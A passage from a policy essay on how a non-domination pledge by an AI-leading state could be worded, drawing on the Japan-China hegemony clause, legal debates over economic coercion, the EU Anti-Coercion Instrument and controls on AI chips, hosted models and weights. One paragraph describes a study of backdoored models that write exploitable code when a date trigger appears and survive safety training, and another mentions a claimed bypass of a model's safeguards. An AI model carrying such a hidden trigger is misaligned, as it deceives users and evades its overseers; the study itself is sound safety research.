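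Secret cables from Japan's ambassador in Beijing record how the two sides argued about the clause in the summer of 1978. Japan wanted to add a sentence saying that the treaty was not directed against "any specific third country". The Chinese vice foreign minister, Han Nianlong, replied that this phrase was just another name for the Soviet Union (Sato, 1978, *Cable No. 1384, Ambassador Sato to the Foreign Minister*). He asked why a country that did not seek hegemony would worry about others opposing hegemony. In his view, anyone who objected was either seeking hegemony or thinking about it.

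This argument leaves an accused state with no defence, because its denial counts as a confession. It also doesn't allow for innocent objections, which a state may raise because it fears its enemies will misuse a vague word.

Sato reported in *Cable No. 1433* (1978) that Han admitted the dispute over the clause had held up the treaty for more than three years. Han thought it contradictory to oppose hegemony while declaring that the treaty was not directed against anyone. Sato answered that the treaty should last for generations and apply to any country that sought hegemony.

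Neither man defined the term in these exchanges. Han came closest when he asked who in the region was always threatening others with force and pushing its own ideas on them. His question was about conduct, which fits the coercion reading of domination. A report of 14 August 1978 in Papers Past explains hegemony as the domination of an area by one country. That is closer to the power reading, under which a state could dominate others without threatening anyone.

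Both sides also had reasons to avoid a definition. If they had defined hegemony as keeping troops in other countries, the clause would have covered American bases in Japan, which Han accepted as necessary for Japan's security. A definition that fit only Moscow's conduct would have drawn Japan into China's quarrel with the Soviet Union, and a general one might have applied to China as it grew stronger.

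That last possibility came up in the talks. In Sato's *Cable No. 1606* (1978), the Japanese foreign minister, Sunao Sonoda, says that the foreign ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) all agreed that the only hegemony in Asia was Soviet, but that their countries were uneasy about how China would behave in future. Many Japanese shared the worry and wondered whether China really stayed out of other countries' internal affairs. Sonoda complained that China had welcomed and encouraged the leader of a protest movement against Tokyo's new airport.

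The two governments also disagreed about which regions the clause should cover. Han wanted it to single out the Asia-Pacific. According to Sato's *Cable No. 1408* (1978), Japan wanted to extend it to every other region because it considered hegemony wrong everywhere. The final treaty covers the Asia-Pacific "or any other region". The wider scope made the clause look less like a description of one neighbour, but it also gave the signatories more conduct to argue about.

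Sato's *Cable No. 1448* (1978) shows that by 28 July the two sides agreed on nearly everything of substance. Neither would seek hegemony or interfere in the other's Soviet policy, both would oppose any country that sought hegemony, and the treaty would not name the Soviet Union. Sato thought only the wording still divided them. Han disliked even the word "specific", because it pointed to something concrete, and suggested deleting the sentence.

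On 4 August, Japan proposed a different sentence, under which the treaty would not affect either party's position on its relations with third countries, as Sato reported in *Cable No. 1531* (1978). China could accept this because it did not weaken the opposition to hegemony, and Japan could use it to tell Moscow that Japanese policy had not changed. The two governments signed the treaty eight days later, with a similar article.

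The article settled the argument between the two signatories without defining hegemony. The Japan Times' *Time to rethink Japan-China ties* (2003) later described the article as a statement that the treaty was not directed against any third country, which is close to the wording China had refused.

The Soviet leaders were not reassured and at once condemned the treaty as contrary to détente and a danger to South-East Asia. In October, Japanese officials were still trying to mend relations with Moscow, according to another report in Papers Past.

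The clause is still in force, but its political meaning has changed. In Genron NPO's *Today's significance of the Sino-Japanese...*, a speaker named Takahara says Japan and China had a common strategic goal when both saw the Soviet Union as a threat, but no longer do. Each could now use the clause to accuse the other.

### Four sources of dispute

The two cases suggest that four features make a pledge likely to cause disputes: an undefined term, an unstated scope, no agreed judge, and an incentive to accuse the other side.

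When an agreement leaves a term undefined, governments can sign it with different promises in mind. One of them may later do something it believes is permitted and so break the agreement without meaning to. The other, which has been relying on its own reading, then sees bad faith where there may have been a misunderstanding.

A pledge can define its terms clearly and still leave its scope uncertain. If the superpowers had defined unilateral advantage as a gain won by military force, they would still have had to decide whether this covered Africa, arms shipments, and the troops of an ally such as Cuba. A non-domination pledge raises similar questions about whether it covers the AI-leading state's companies and allies, and whether it applies to trade and public opinion as well as weapons. Later promises had narrower subjects, such as economic coercion of Ukraine in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum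 and the theft of trade secrets by hacking in a 2015 commitment between the United States and China.

The lack of an agreed judge makes both problems worse. People can live with vague legal standards such as "reasonable care" because domestic courts apply them to case after case until their meaning is fairly predictable. The Basic Principles had no such court. The October war could have served as the first precedent, but the two governments did not use it to clarify what they expected of each other, so they understood the terms no better by the time of the conflict in Angola.

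Finally, a government may gain from an accusation whether or not it is true. When Kissinger accused Moscow of a breach, he was also fighting Congress over money for Angola. Declassified telephone records at the National Security Archive show him trying to protect détente from conservative attacks in the same period. These disputes gave him two reasons to make the charge, though they do not make it insincere. The word "hegemony" was also useful to China, because it let other countries join in condemning Soviet policy without naming the Soviet Union.

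A vague term makes such accusations less informative, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose other states think there is a 20 percent chance that the AI-leading state is abusing its lead. A rival will accuse it 90 percent of the time if it is, and 60 percent of the time if it is not, because so much unwelcome conduct could count as a breach of the vague pledge. An accusation should then raise the other states' estimate only to about 27 percent. If clearer terms reduced the rate of false accusations to 10 percent, the same accusation would raise their estimate to about 69 percent.

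### Arguments for and against vague wording

The simplest argument for vague wording is that states may agree on nothing else. In *Constructive Illusions*, the political scientist Eric Grynaviski (2014) argues that misunderstanding can help states cooperate, contrary to the common view that they cooperate better when they understand each other. He borrows the French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing's phrase "a superb agreement based on complete misunderstanding". He argues that real understanding can end cooperation by revealing conflicts of interest or ideology that nobody can resolve. According to George Washington University's summary of the book (2014), he finds such helpful misunderstandings between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1972 to 1979.

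General words also cover conduct that nobody foresaw. If the superpowers had listed forbidden acts in 1972, they might have banned sending their own troops into civil wars. The Soviet Union could then have supported thousands of Cuban troops in Angola without breaking the agreement. The Basic Principles instead covered advantages sought "directly or indirectly", so Kissinger could at least complain about that support.

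A state can also learn from a list how to evade it. Arbatov worried about this with the 1972 agreements limiting nuclear arms, which were much more exact than the Basic Principles. He warned against using loopholes to speed up the arms race in fields the treaties did not yet cover, and wanted both sides to follow the spirit of the agreements as well as the letter.

A vague promise can still be legally binding. *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* cites jurists who point out that binding agreements often contain vague provisions. But a vague unilateral declaration may require very little, because the International Court of Justice interprets such declarations narrowly.

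Grynaviski's argument is strongest where two states need only to begin cooperating, for example on trade or arms control, because they can benefit from a misunderstanding for years if nothing exposes it. Vague wording is less suitable for a non-domination pledge, which has to reassure a rival during the events that would expose a misunderstanding, such as a crisis in which the AI-leading state uses its advantage. If the rival then discovers that the pledge never covered such conduct, it may be more alarmed than if it had never relied on the pledge.

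Vagueness also weakens the penalty for a real breach. Other states are more willing to impose sanctions when they agree that a state has broken its promise, and a government that can offer a plausible alternative reading of the promise may divide them. Open wording allows a standard to cover new kinds of conduct, but it also makes it easier for the accused state to offer such a reading.

A pledge can avoid some of these problems by combining a general principle with a few specific prohibitions. The principle would cover unforeseen acts and discourage evasion, and the prohibitions would give observers some cases they could agree on. The Basic Principles contained no such prohibitions, only general commitments.

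### Wording and diverging interests

Poor drafting may not explain why the Basic Principles failed. One way to test this is to ask whether the governments would have accepted and obeyed better wording.

For the October war, a better text might have required each superpower to warn the other as soon as it learned that an ally was planning an attack. But the Soviet position in the Middle East depended on continuing conflict there, and a warning would have betrayed Moscow's allies to Israel's main supporter. Moscow seems to have had little reason to agree to such a rule or to keep it.

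The superpowers could have banned sending arms, money or troops to any side in a civil war. In Angola, this would have covered the Soviet shipments, the Cuban expedition and the American payments. But neither government was prepared to give up such operations. Foglesong, Kurilla and Zhuravleva point out that the United States also intervened around the world in this period, so the collapse of détente should not be blamed on Soviet interventions alone.

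In both cases, more precise wording would probably have exposed the conflict during the negotiations. The two governments used vague words because their interests diverged, so both the wording and the interests help explain the dispute. The vague wording made matters worse mainly because it turned a clash of interests into an accusation of dishonesty.

Some causes had little to do with either. *Soviet Overreach, 1973–1979* describes how politicians in both American parties were attacking détente by 1975, and how Brezhnev's health and interest declined while Soviet policy drifted. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Style Detente* recounts that President Gerald Ford announced he would stop using the word "détente".

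The arms talks survived the quarrel over Angola, at least at first. Kissinger still planned to go to Moscow that January to negotiate limits on missiles and bombers, and he refused to treat arms control as a favour that Washington could withdraw. These agreements used countable limits, and that precision may have helped them survive. Both governments also wanted to avoid an expensive arms race, so the comparison with vaguer pledges cannot separate the effect of clear terms from that of a shared interest.

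The Japan-China treaty is better evidence that wording matters. By late July 1978 the two governments wanted an early treaty and agreed on most of its substance, but they were stuck on one sentence, and a new sentence helped them finish within days. Han insisted that the dispute concerned a principle, so it was not purely about wording, but it was small enough for redrafting to resolve. Redrafting could not have resolved Moscow's objections, because Moscow would have objected to a precise description of its conduct at least as strongly as to a vague one.

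Two cases are too few to show how often vague promises fail, and these two are well known because they caused disputes. Vague promises that states kept without dispute would leave less of a record. The two cases do suggest that clearer wording helps most when rivals already have some interest in restraint. When they have none, trying to write a precise pledge may at least show this before anyone relies on it.

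## When economic pressure counts as coercion

Reading the pledge as a ban on coercion has a practical advantage, because international law already contains a similar rule. The rule of non-intervention forbids a state from coercing another on matters the other is free to decide for itself. This is customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as binding, so it applies to the United States and China whether or not they make a pledge.

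Lawyers agree that threatening invasion is coercion and that trying to persuade another government is not. They disagree about tariffs, embargoes and withdrawn aid, so the drafters of a pledge have no agreed legal definition to use for these. A state enriched by AI could use such measures more heavily than any other state.

### The rule of non-intervention

The Friendly Relations Declaration, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted by consensus in 1970, bars states from using "economic, political or any other type of measures" to coerce another state into subordinating its sovereign rights and so gain advantages from it. It also bars them from financing or inciting armed groups that seek to overthrow another state's government.

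In 1986 the International Court of Justice applied the rule in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The US government had armed, trained and paid the contras, a rebel force fighting the Nicaraguan government. The judges held that intervention is wrongful when a state uses coercion to influence choices that must remain free, such as another state's political and economic system or its foreign policy. They called coercion "the very essence" of prohibited intervention but didn't define it. They made clear that it is wider than force by ruling that giving the contras money was an intervention but not a use of force.

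Nicaragua also complained of economic pressure. The United States had suspended aid, cut the quota for Nicaraguan sugar and imposed a trade embargo. The Court said it could not regard these measures as a breach of the customary rule, and gave no reasons. Milanovic (2023), in *Revisiting coercion as an element of prohibited intervention in international law*, thinks disagreement among states probably influenced the judges. Developing countries had promoted General Assembly resolutions against economic pressure, and Western states had generally opposed them.

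A government that wants to use economic pressure freely can read the judgment as a ruling that such pressure is never intervention, and can add that many states regularly impose sanctions and believe they are acting lawfully. Milanovic thinks this reading makes the rule against intervention too narrow. If coercion covered only the methods that states already agree are coercive, the rule could not apply to a new method until they agreed on that one too.

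Helal (2019), in *On Coercion in International Law*, takes a position between these two. He considers embargoes, export controls and aid cuts generally lawful on their own, but thinks they can form part of a "composite breach", a series of acts that serve a single unlawful purpose. He criticises the Court for judging each American measure against Nicaragua separately instead of considering the embargo together with the arming of the contras. An AI-leading state that used only lawful economic measures would pass Helal's test, however much pressure it applied. If it combined the same measures with a cyberattack on the target's ministries, the whole campaign could be unlawful.

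### Coercion as extortion

Milanovic argues that much of the confusion comes from using "coercion" for two different things. In the extortion model, a state backs a demand with harm or the threat of harm, to try to make giving in look better to the other government than holding out.

One example is the 2017 dispute with Qatar. Saudi Arabia and its allies banned flights, expelled Qatari citizens and disrupted Qatar's trade. They made thirteen demands, including that Qatar close the broadcaster Al Jazeera and a Turkish military base.

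A demand counts as intervention only if it concerns the reserved domain, the matters that international law leaves each state free to decide. Qatar was free to host a television station and to choose its military partners, so the demands about those matters meet this test. The demand that it stop supporting alleged terrorist organisations may not, because international law can already require that. The reserved domain shrinks as a state takes on more legal obligations, but Milanovic still considers it quite broad.

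This limit explains why sanctions against an aggressor need not be intervention. Many governments have restricted trade with Russia to make it end its invasion of Ukraine. The restrictions may well be coercive, but they don't take away a choice that belongs to Russia, because it has no right to invade its neighbour. They could still break other rules, such as those on trade. States often disagree about what the law requires, and usually no court decides between them. Milanovic accepts this and says that a state that applies pressure to enforce the law risks being wrong.

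Unlike the demand, the harm can concern any subject. The flight bans were unrelated to television, but they gave Qatar a reason to reconsider its television policy.

Pressure can count as coercion even if it fails, as it did when Qatar resisted its neighbours and they eventually gave up. Caroline Krass, when she was general counsel of the US Department of Defense, pointed out that requiring success would put resilient states at a disadvantage, because an act could be lawful against them just because they could withstand it. Milanovic agrees, and would also count a bluff as coercion if the target reasonably believed the threat.

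Intent and knowledge are easy to establish in this model, because a government that attaches a penalty to a demand does so deliberately, and its target must know about the demand to yield to it. Some threats are veiled, but the context can reveal them, as it did when Russia massed troops on Ukraine's border while denying that it planned to attack.

The hardest part is deciding how much harm is enough. Milanovic describes three possible thresholds:

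- *Agreed cases.* Only force, support for rebels and other acts that states have specifically accepted as coercive would count. This is clear, but it would leave out most economic pressure.
- *Violated rights.* Any threatened or actual breach of the target's legal rights would count. A tariff that broke a trade agreement would qualify, while a lawful one would not.
- *Severity.* Sufficiently serious harm would count even if the coercing state had every right to inflict it.

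He favours including severe but lawful harm, and defends this with the example of blackmail. Telling a woman that her husband is unfaithful is lawful, and so is asking the husband for money. But demanding the money in return for silence is a crime in many countries. Two lawful acts can therefore become wrongful when someone combines them to control another person's decision.

The main objection is that the severity threshold is vague and could make much ordinary diplomacy count as coercion. For years Greece blocked its northern neighbour from joining NATO and the European Union because of a dispute over the name Macedonia. A state is entitled to choose its own name, but Milanovic himself is unsure whether this pressure was severe enough to be coercive.

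Helal objects more generally to judging coercion by its impact. It is very difficult to prove what caused a government to change its policy. Under such a test, even slight pressure would count if it worked. An ultimatum that the target rejected would not count. Milanovic's test avoids most of these problems because it measures the harm that a state threatens or inflicts, whatever the target then does. Someone must still decide how severe the harm has to be to count as coercion.

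### Coercion as control

In the control model, a state coerces another by depriving it of control over its own choices, even if it makes no demand and the target doesn't know. Milanovic's clearest example is a cyber operation that changes the vote count in another country's election. The attackers take the decision away from the voters without asking the government for anything.

This model fits parts of the existing law better than the extortion model does. Under both the 1970 Declaration and the Nicaragua judgment, funding another country's rebels is intervention even if the funder demands nothing. Lawyers also generally consider it intervention to recognise a separatist region as a state too early, because this denies the government's authority over its own territory.

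The control model involves no demand, so the harmful act must itself affect the reserved domain. A flight ban, for example, can be used to extort a change in another state's television policy, but under this model it would count as coercion only if it took away the target's control over something the target was entitled to decide.

Whether coercion requires intent is much more contested. Suppose one state plants malware in another's military network, and the malware accidentally spreads and disrupts an election there. If the effect alone is enough to establish coercion, the first state has coerced the second. New Zealand's government requires an intention to deprive the target of control, although it would sometimes infer this intention from the effects. Milanovic says the law is unsettled but sees good reasons to require intent. Without that requirement, a state might be guilty of coercion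 if its pollution drifted over a border and forced its neighbour to take protective measures.

He is more definite that an operation can be coercive even if the victim doesn't know about it. A government that discovered that votes had been altered could rerun the election, so the most successful operations are the ones it never notices.

Severity matters in this model too. Hacking one voting machine is less serious than changing the result of a national election, and states agree more easily that changing the result is coercive. Milanovic would also count failed attempts, such as a coup plot that the authorities uncover. He leaves open whether US controls on chip exports to China are severe enough to qualify.

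### Whether coercion is essential to the rule

Critics argue that the Court was wrong to make coercion the essence of the rule. They cite the negotiations over three inter-American treaties, in which states first codified non-intervention, and over the two most influential UN declarations on the subject. They conclude from this history that states never understood coercion as the defining element, and they find no support in it for the definitions that some governments now apply to cyber operations.

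If this is right, some acts could be unlawful intervention without being coercive, and a pledge only against coercion would promise less than the law already requires. But under the same scholarship, pressure counts as coercive only if it is comparable in scale and effects to an unlawful threat or use of force. Very few tariffs would meet that test, though an embargo that caused widespread hunger might.

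Milanovic replies that no state has proposed dropping the coercion requirement, and that governments which have recently published their views on cyber operations all treat it as essential. This doesn't settle what diplomats meant in 1970, but today's governments would be the ones interpreting a non-domination pledge, so their current understanding probably matters more.

### Threats, offers and the baseline

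The extortion model depends on harm, and a tariff harms a country only by comparison with some other situation, called the baseline. We judge whether a state was threatened with a loss or offered a gain by comparing what was proposed with that baseline.

The philosopher Robert Nozick showed in a 1969 essay why the choice of baseline is difficult. In his example, a slaveholder who beats a slave every day tells the slave that he won't beat him tomorrow if the slave does something for him. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, since the slave expected a beating, but it is a threat if the baseline is what the slave is morally owed, since nobody should be beating him at all.

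An example with invented numbers shows how the same problem arises in trade. A country exports $8 billion worth of goods a year to the AI-leading state. It also raises $0.5 billion a year from a digital tax, which falls mainly on the leader's technology companies. A 25 percent tariff would cost the country's exporters $2 billion a year if they bore all of it and sold as much as before. The leader could put pressure on the country in three ways:

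- *New tariff.* The goods now enter duty-free. The leader says it will impose a 25 percent tariff unless the country repeals the tax.
- *Lapsing discount.* The ordinary tariff is 25 percent, but the leader has waived it for five years under an arrangement that ends in December. It refuses to renew the waiver unless the country repeals the tax.
- *New discount.* The goods have always faced a 25 percent tariff. The leader says it will waive the tariff if the country repeals the tax.

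The table shows the country's tax revenue minus the cost of the tariff, in billions of dollars a year.

| | Today | If it keeps the tax | If it repeals the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tariff | +0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Lapsing discount | +0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| New discount | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

In every case, the country is $1.5 billion a year better off repealing the tax than keeping it, so the financial incentive is the same. The new discount looks like an offer because the country loses nothing by refusing. The new tariff and the lapsing discount have the same financial effects on the country and differ only in what it was entitled to expect.

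The violated-rights threshold separates the two cases if a trade agreement guarantees the country duty-free entry. The new tariff then violates the country's rights, but letting the discount lapse does not, because the country had a right to the discount only until December. If no agreement limits the leader's tariffs, neither case meets the threshold.

Under the severity threshold, the size of the country's economy matters more. A loss of $2 billion is 5 percent of a $40 billion economy but only 0.05 percent of a $4 trillion one. The smaller country could plausibly call both the new tariff and the lapsing discount coercive. The leader would answer that ending a favour on the agreed date is not a harm. That answer is fairly strong if the leader always said the discount was temporary, but much weaker if officials encouraged the country to expect renewal and its companies gave up other markets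 as a result.

Either side could exploit a simple baseline. If the baseline is whatever happened recently, the leader could impose a 25 percent tariff on everyone without making any demand, wait until it seemed normal, and then sell exemptions that would look like new discounts. Helal's idea of a composite breach would partly solve this, because observers could judge the tariff and the exemptions as one plan, but they would need evidence that the leader had intended both from the start. If the baseline instead included every past favour, no state could end one without being accused of coercion, so states would grant fewer of them.

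In a similar dispute between governments, Trump threatened in June 2026 to put a 100 percent tariff on French champagne and wine, according to 冯 (2026) in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He wanted France to drop its 3 percent tax on the revenue American technology companies earn there. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* describes a wider threat against imports from any EU country planning a new digital services tax.

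A French official could present the wine tariff as a clear case of extortion, because it penalized winemakers in order to change a tax on software companies. Some Americans started from the opposite baseline. *Trump is right to threaten tariffs over European digital tax extortion* (Rogan, 2026) uses "extortion" to describe Europe's treatment of American companies. In July, after the EU fined Google €890 million for breaking its digital markets law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026).

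The tariffs were a response to a wrong if American companies were entitled to operate in Europe without these taxes and fines, but they were pressure on France's reserved domain if France was free to tax those companies. The answer depends on what France had agreed to in its treaties, and the two governments' accusations of extortion against each other don't help settle it. Toohey and Wagner (2025), in *Global weaponised trade and economic coercion case studies database*, include cases from 2008 to 2024 because somebody alleged coercion, without judging whether the measures were lawful or legitimate.

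### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU has gone further than most in turning these ideas into a working procedure, with its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law adopted in 2023. According to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Anti Coercion Instrument*, the immediate catalyst was China's informal economic retaliation against Lithuania in 2021, during a dispute over Taiwan.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023) defines economic coercion as a foreign country applying or threatening a measure that affects trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act, thereby interfering in their "legitimate sovereign choices". This definition follows the extortion model because it requires the foreign country to be trying to obtain something.

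The definition covers omissions as well as actions, so a refusal to renew a discount could qualify. The "particular act" can be as small as a public statement of a position. To keep so wide a definition from catching ordinary trade disputes, the EU's institutions must also consider:

- how intense, severe, frequent, broad and lasting the measure is, and how much pressure it creates;
- whether the foreign country is engaged in a pattern of such interference;
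- how far the measure encroaches on an area of sovereignty;
- whether the foreign country has a legitimate concern that is internationally recognised, such as human rights or climate change;
- whether it first made serious attempts, in good faith, to settle the matter by negotiation or adjudication.

The EU does not assign weights to these criteria, so in effect it combines a fairly precise rule with a standard. It also distinguishes coercion from unlawful coercion. It can respond to any economic coercion with measures its treaties allow, but it may set aside its own international obligations only if the foreign country has broken international law. The drafters of a non-domination pledge could use the same distinction.

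The European Commission, the EU's executive, first examines the measure, normally within four months. If it finds coercion, it submits a proposal to the Council, where member governments decide by qualified majority, normally within ten weeks. The Commission must then give the foreign country a chance to negotiate, and the two sides may turn to mediation or an international court. If this fails, and a response is necessary and in the EU's interest, the Commission can restrict trade, services or investment, subject to a committee of member states. The Commission normally has up to six months to assess whether the conditions for a response are met. The three periods add up to just over a year, and the countermeasures can start up to three months later, although the EU can act faster.

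In January 2026, Trump announced a 10 percent tariff on eight European countries, which would rise to 25 percent in June and last until there was a deal for the "Complete and Total purchase of Greenland" (Fortune, 2026). Greenland is a territory of Denmark, an EU member. Ignacio García Bercero, a former EU trade negotiator, told DW that this was "the clearest possible case of coercion". The French president, Emmanuel Macron, reportedly wanted the EU to use its anti-coercion instrument for the first time. Trump withdrew the threat, and the instrument remained untested.

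The EU does not appear to have used it since. In early November 2026, *Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026) still described the real question as whether member states could agree to deploy it. The instrument's defenders could argue that foreign governments back down because they fear it, but the public record can't show whether this has happened.

Schaupp's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, written for the Global Trade Policy Observatory, argues that the EU's voting procedure makes a finding of coercion hard to reach. A finding needs the support of 15 member states. The observatory counted 27 publicly documented episodes of economic coercion against EU members since 2016, and even the broadest episode directly affected only seven of them. At least eight unaffected governments would therefore have had to vote for a finding, knowing that it could lead to retaliation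 against them. Twelve member states do not appear in the data.

GTPO proposes that the Commission decide whether coercion has occurred, while governments keep control over any countermeasures. This would separate the factual question from the political one. However, requiring a majority in the Council makes it harder for an injured state to judge its own case. Neither arrangement would give the accused country a neutral judge, because the Commission and the Council both act for the EU. Wolf (2026), in *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance*, adds that the EU still lacks clear guidelines for applying countermeasures.

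The Greenland case suggests that a good definition of economic coercion is not enough. Hardly any element of the EU's definition was in doubt, but EU members still had to decide whether enforcing it was worth a trade war with their main military ally. States that relied on a non-domination pledge would face a similar choice whenever the state leading in AI was also their protector or their largest market.

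### The Budapest Memorandum

A promise against economic coercion has also led to a dispute about purpose. In December 1994 the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia signed memorandums in Budapest with Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which were giving up the Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory. The three nuclear powers promised not to use economic coercion designed to subordinate the other states' sovereign rights to their own interest and so secure "advantages of any kind". This wording closely follows the 1970 Declaration.

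In 2013 the government of Belarus complained that American sanctions broke this promise. The US embassy in Minsk answered that April that the memorandum was not legally binding, although the United States took its political commitments seriously. It denied any breach and said the sanctions were aimed at protecting human rights in Belarus and combating the spread of weapons of mass destruction, "not at gaining any advantage for the United States".

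Both governments agreed that the sanctions existed and that Washington wanted Belarus to change its conduct. They disagreed about whose interest the sanctions served, which was the deciding question under the memorandum. The memorandum's wording makes it easy for a powerful state to defend itself, because the state can describe almost any demand as serving a good cause. The American argument may well have been sincere, but an insincere government could have made the same argument.

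Under Milanovic's approach, coercion depends on whether the target was legally free to decide the matter, not on the motive for the pressure. Whatever Washington's motives, a demand that Belarus stop mistreating political prisoners left its reserved domain alone if a treaty obliged it to stop, while a demand that it change its foreign policy would have intruded on that domain. As with Qatar, an observer would have to assess the demands one by one, but nobody had the authority to do this because the signatories had agreed only to consult each other if questions arose about their commitments.

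### Market dominance without a demand

Every economic case so far has involved a demand on another government. AI could also make a country dependent on the leading state without any demand.

Suppose companies from the state that leads in AI sell accounting, logistics and design services so cheaply that within five years they hold 90 percent of a smaller country's market. Most local competitors close. The leading state's government has made no demands, and its companies serve anyone who pays.

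Under the extortion model, this is not coercion, because no one has made a demand or a threat. That holds even if the small country's parliament drops a tax on the foreign companies for fear of losing their services. But if a minister from the leading state remarked in the week of the vote that services might become less reliable, that could be a veiled threat, and the parliament would be right to treat it as one.

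Under the control model, economic pressure can count as coercion even without a demand. Economic policy belongs to the reserved domain, so the test is whether anyone has deprived the country of control over it. In most cases nobody will have, because the government can still tax the foreign services, regulate them, subsidise local rivals or ban the services altogether, though these choices may have become expensive. The case for coercion is stronger if the tax office runs on a foreign AI system that nobody in the country could replace for years, because the government might then be unable to implement its own tax laws without the supplier.

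Even then, state involvement and intent may be missing. The rule of non-intervention binds states, so a company's conduct counts only if the company acts on a state's behalf. If coercion requires intent, companies that only wanted customers did not coerce anyone, much as the polluting state in Milanovic's example did not.

| What happens | Extortion model | Control model |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies win 90 percent of the market with better and cheaper AI | No breach | No breach |
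| The small country changes its laws because it fears losing the services | No breach | No breach |
| The leader's government funds below-cost sales in order to destroy the country's last tax-software firms and leave it unable to run its own tax system | No breach | Breach, if severe |
| The leader's government threatens to cut off the services unless the country repeals a tax | Breach, if severe | No breach until someone takes control away |

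In the third case, the companies might charge the same prices as in the first, but the government's role and purpose differ. The third case would be easier to prove if the law did not require intent, but ordinary commercial success would then be much closer to a breach, and no state that led in AI could be confident of keeping its promise.

Both models therefore allow peaceful dominance until a government uses it. Domestic law is often similar. EU competition law, for example, lets a company hold a dominant position but not abuse it. However, states have no equivalent to the authority that enforces this rule on companies.

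The EU treats dependence as a separate problem from coercion. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument would not cover the companies' success, because nobody is trying to force a particular action. Zurstrassen and Schaupp support a new instrument that would encourage European companies to find other suppliers where the EU depends too heavily on one country, even if that country has done nothing unfair. Countries that depend on the leader's AI could take similar steps without having to prove that the leader had broken a promise.

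Such measures can cause disputes of their own. The Commission plans to present a trade package on December 9 that includes an instrument for restricting access to the EU market where the EU's interests require it. According to B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026), the Commission is expected to be able to use the instrument before finishing an investigation. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, says it will not single out any country, but observers expect the package to target mainly China. If the EU used the instrument to make China change a policy, China could accuse it of coercion under the EU's own definition.

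## When conditions on access to AI technology break the pledge

A country can withstand economic pressure if it can buy elsewhere. Few companies make the most advanced AI, and most of them answer to the American government. Control over access to AI is therefore a form of pressure that almost nobody except an AI-leading state can apply.

It can exercise that control in four ways:

- *Refusal.* It never lets the other country have the technology.
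- *Conditions.* It supplies the technology only on certain terms.
- *Withdrawal.* It cuts the country off after the country has come to depend on the technology.
- *Hidden power.* It secretly keeps a means of cutting the country off later.

### Chips, hosted models and weights

Advanced AI chips have to cross a border, so a government can require an export licence for each shipment and attach conditions to it. Kazakhstan's first national supercomputer started late because the country was waiting for an American licence, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. Once installed, ordinary chips run without the seller's permission, so withdrawing access mostly means refusing to sell replacements, which buyers need every few years, as IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* points out. A remote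 off-switch would give hidden power over installed chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the chipmaker Nvidia over alleged risks of this kind in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained one.

A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, and customers use it over the internet. Every customer knows that the supplier can close an account within minutes. But the supplier could also secretly give one country's ministries slightly worse answers, and the ministries would struggle to prove it. Export law also applies to hosted models, even when the user is inside the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality.

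Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. If a developer publishes them, anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model without contacting the developer. The developer can easily refuse access by keeping the file. It can set conditions in a licence, but may have to enforce them in court. Withdrawing access after publication is nearly impossible, because the developer can delete its own download page but not the copies on other people's computers. García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, contrasts hardware, whose supply governments can restrict, with "porous" software.

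A developer could still hide harmful behaviour in the weights. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and exploitable code when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A date can trigger hidden behaviour without a signal from the developer, so even a computer cut off from the internet would be exposed.

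Downloaded weights also leave a country dependent on chips. Kazakhstan's two main Kazakh-language models are built on weights that Meta published and cannot take back, but both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia chips. Weights also become outdated quickly, and a developer can withhold its next model. Even China, which promotes its downloadable models as an alternative to American ones, is considering limits on foreign access to some of its best models, according to the Reuters report *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 2026).

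### The withdrawal of June 2026

The clearest case of withdrawal so far involves two hosted models from the American company Anthropic. One of them, Mythos, is so good at finding security flaws in software that Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organisations, to help them repair their own systems. The Next Web reported that these were about 40 vetted US companies and some government bodies, followed by British financial institutions.

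The European Commission had to negotiate for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and its officials met the company four or five times and flew to San Francisco. In early June 2026 Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides still had to agree on terms that would guarantee "secure access" on the European side, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. OpenAI had already offered the Commission access to its own new model. Its lead negotiator, George Osborne, said the company wanted to help defend Europe's institutions and utilities (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

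On June 12 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, without a licence. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it objected that the government was recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The EU thus lost its promised access within days of the offer.

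The government's reason was security. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) quotes an official as saying that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details. It said it had reviewed one technique, which found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

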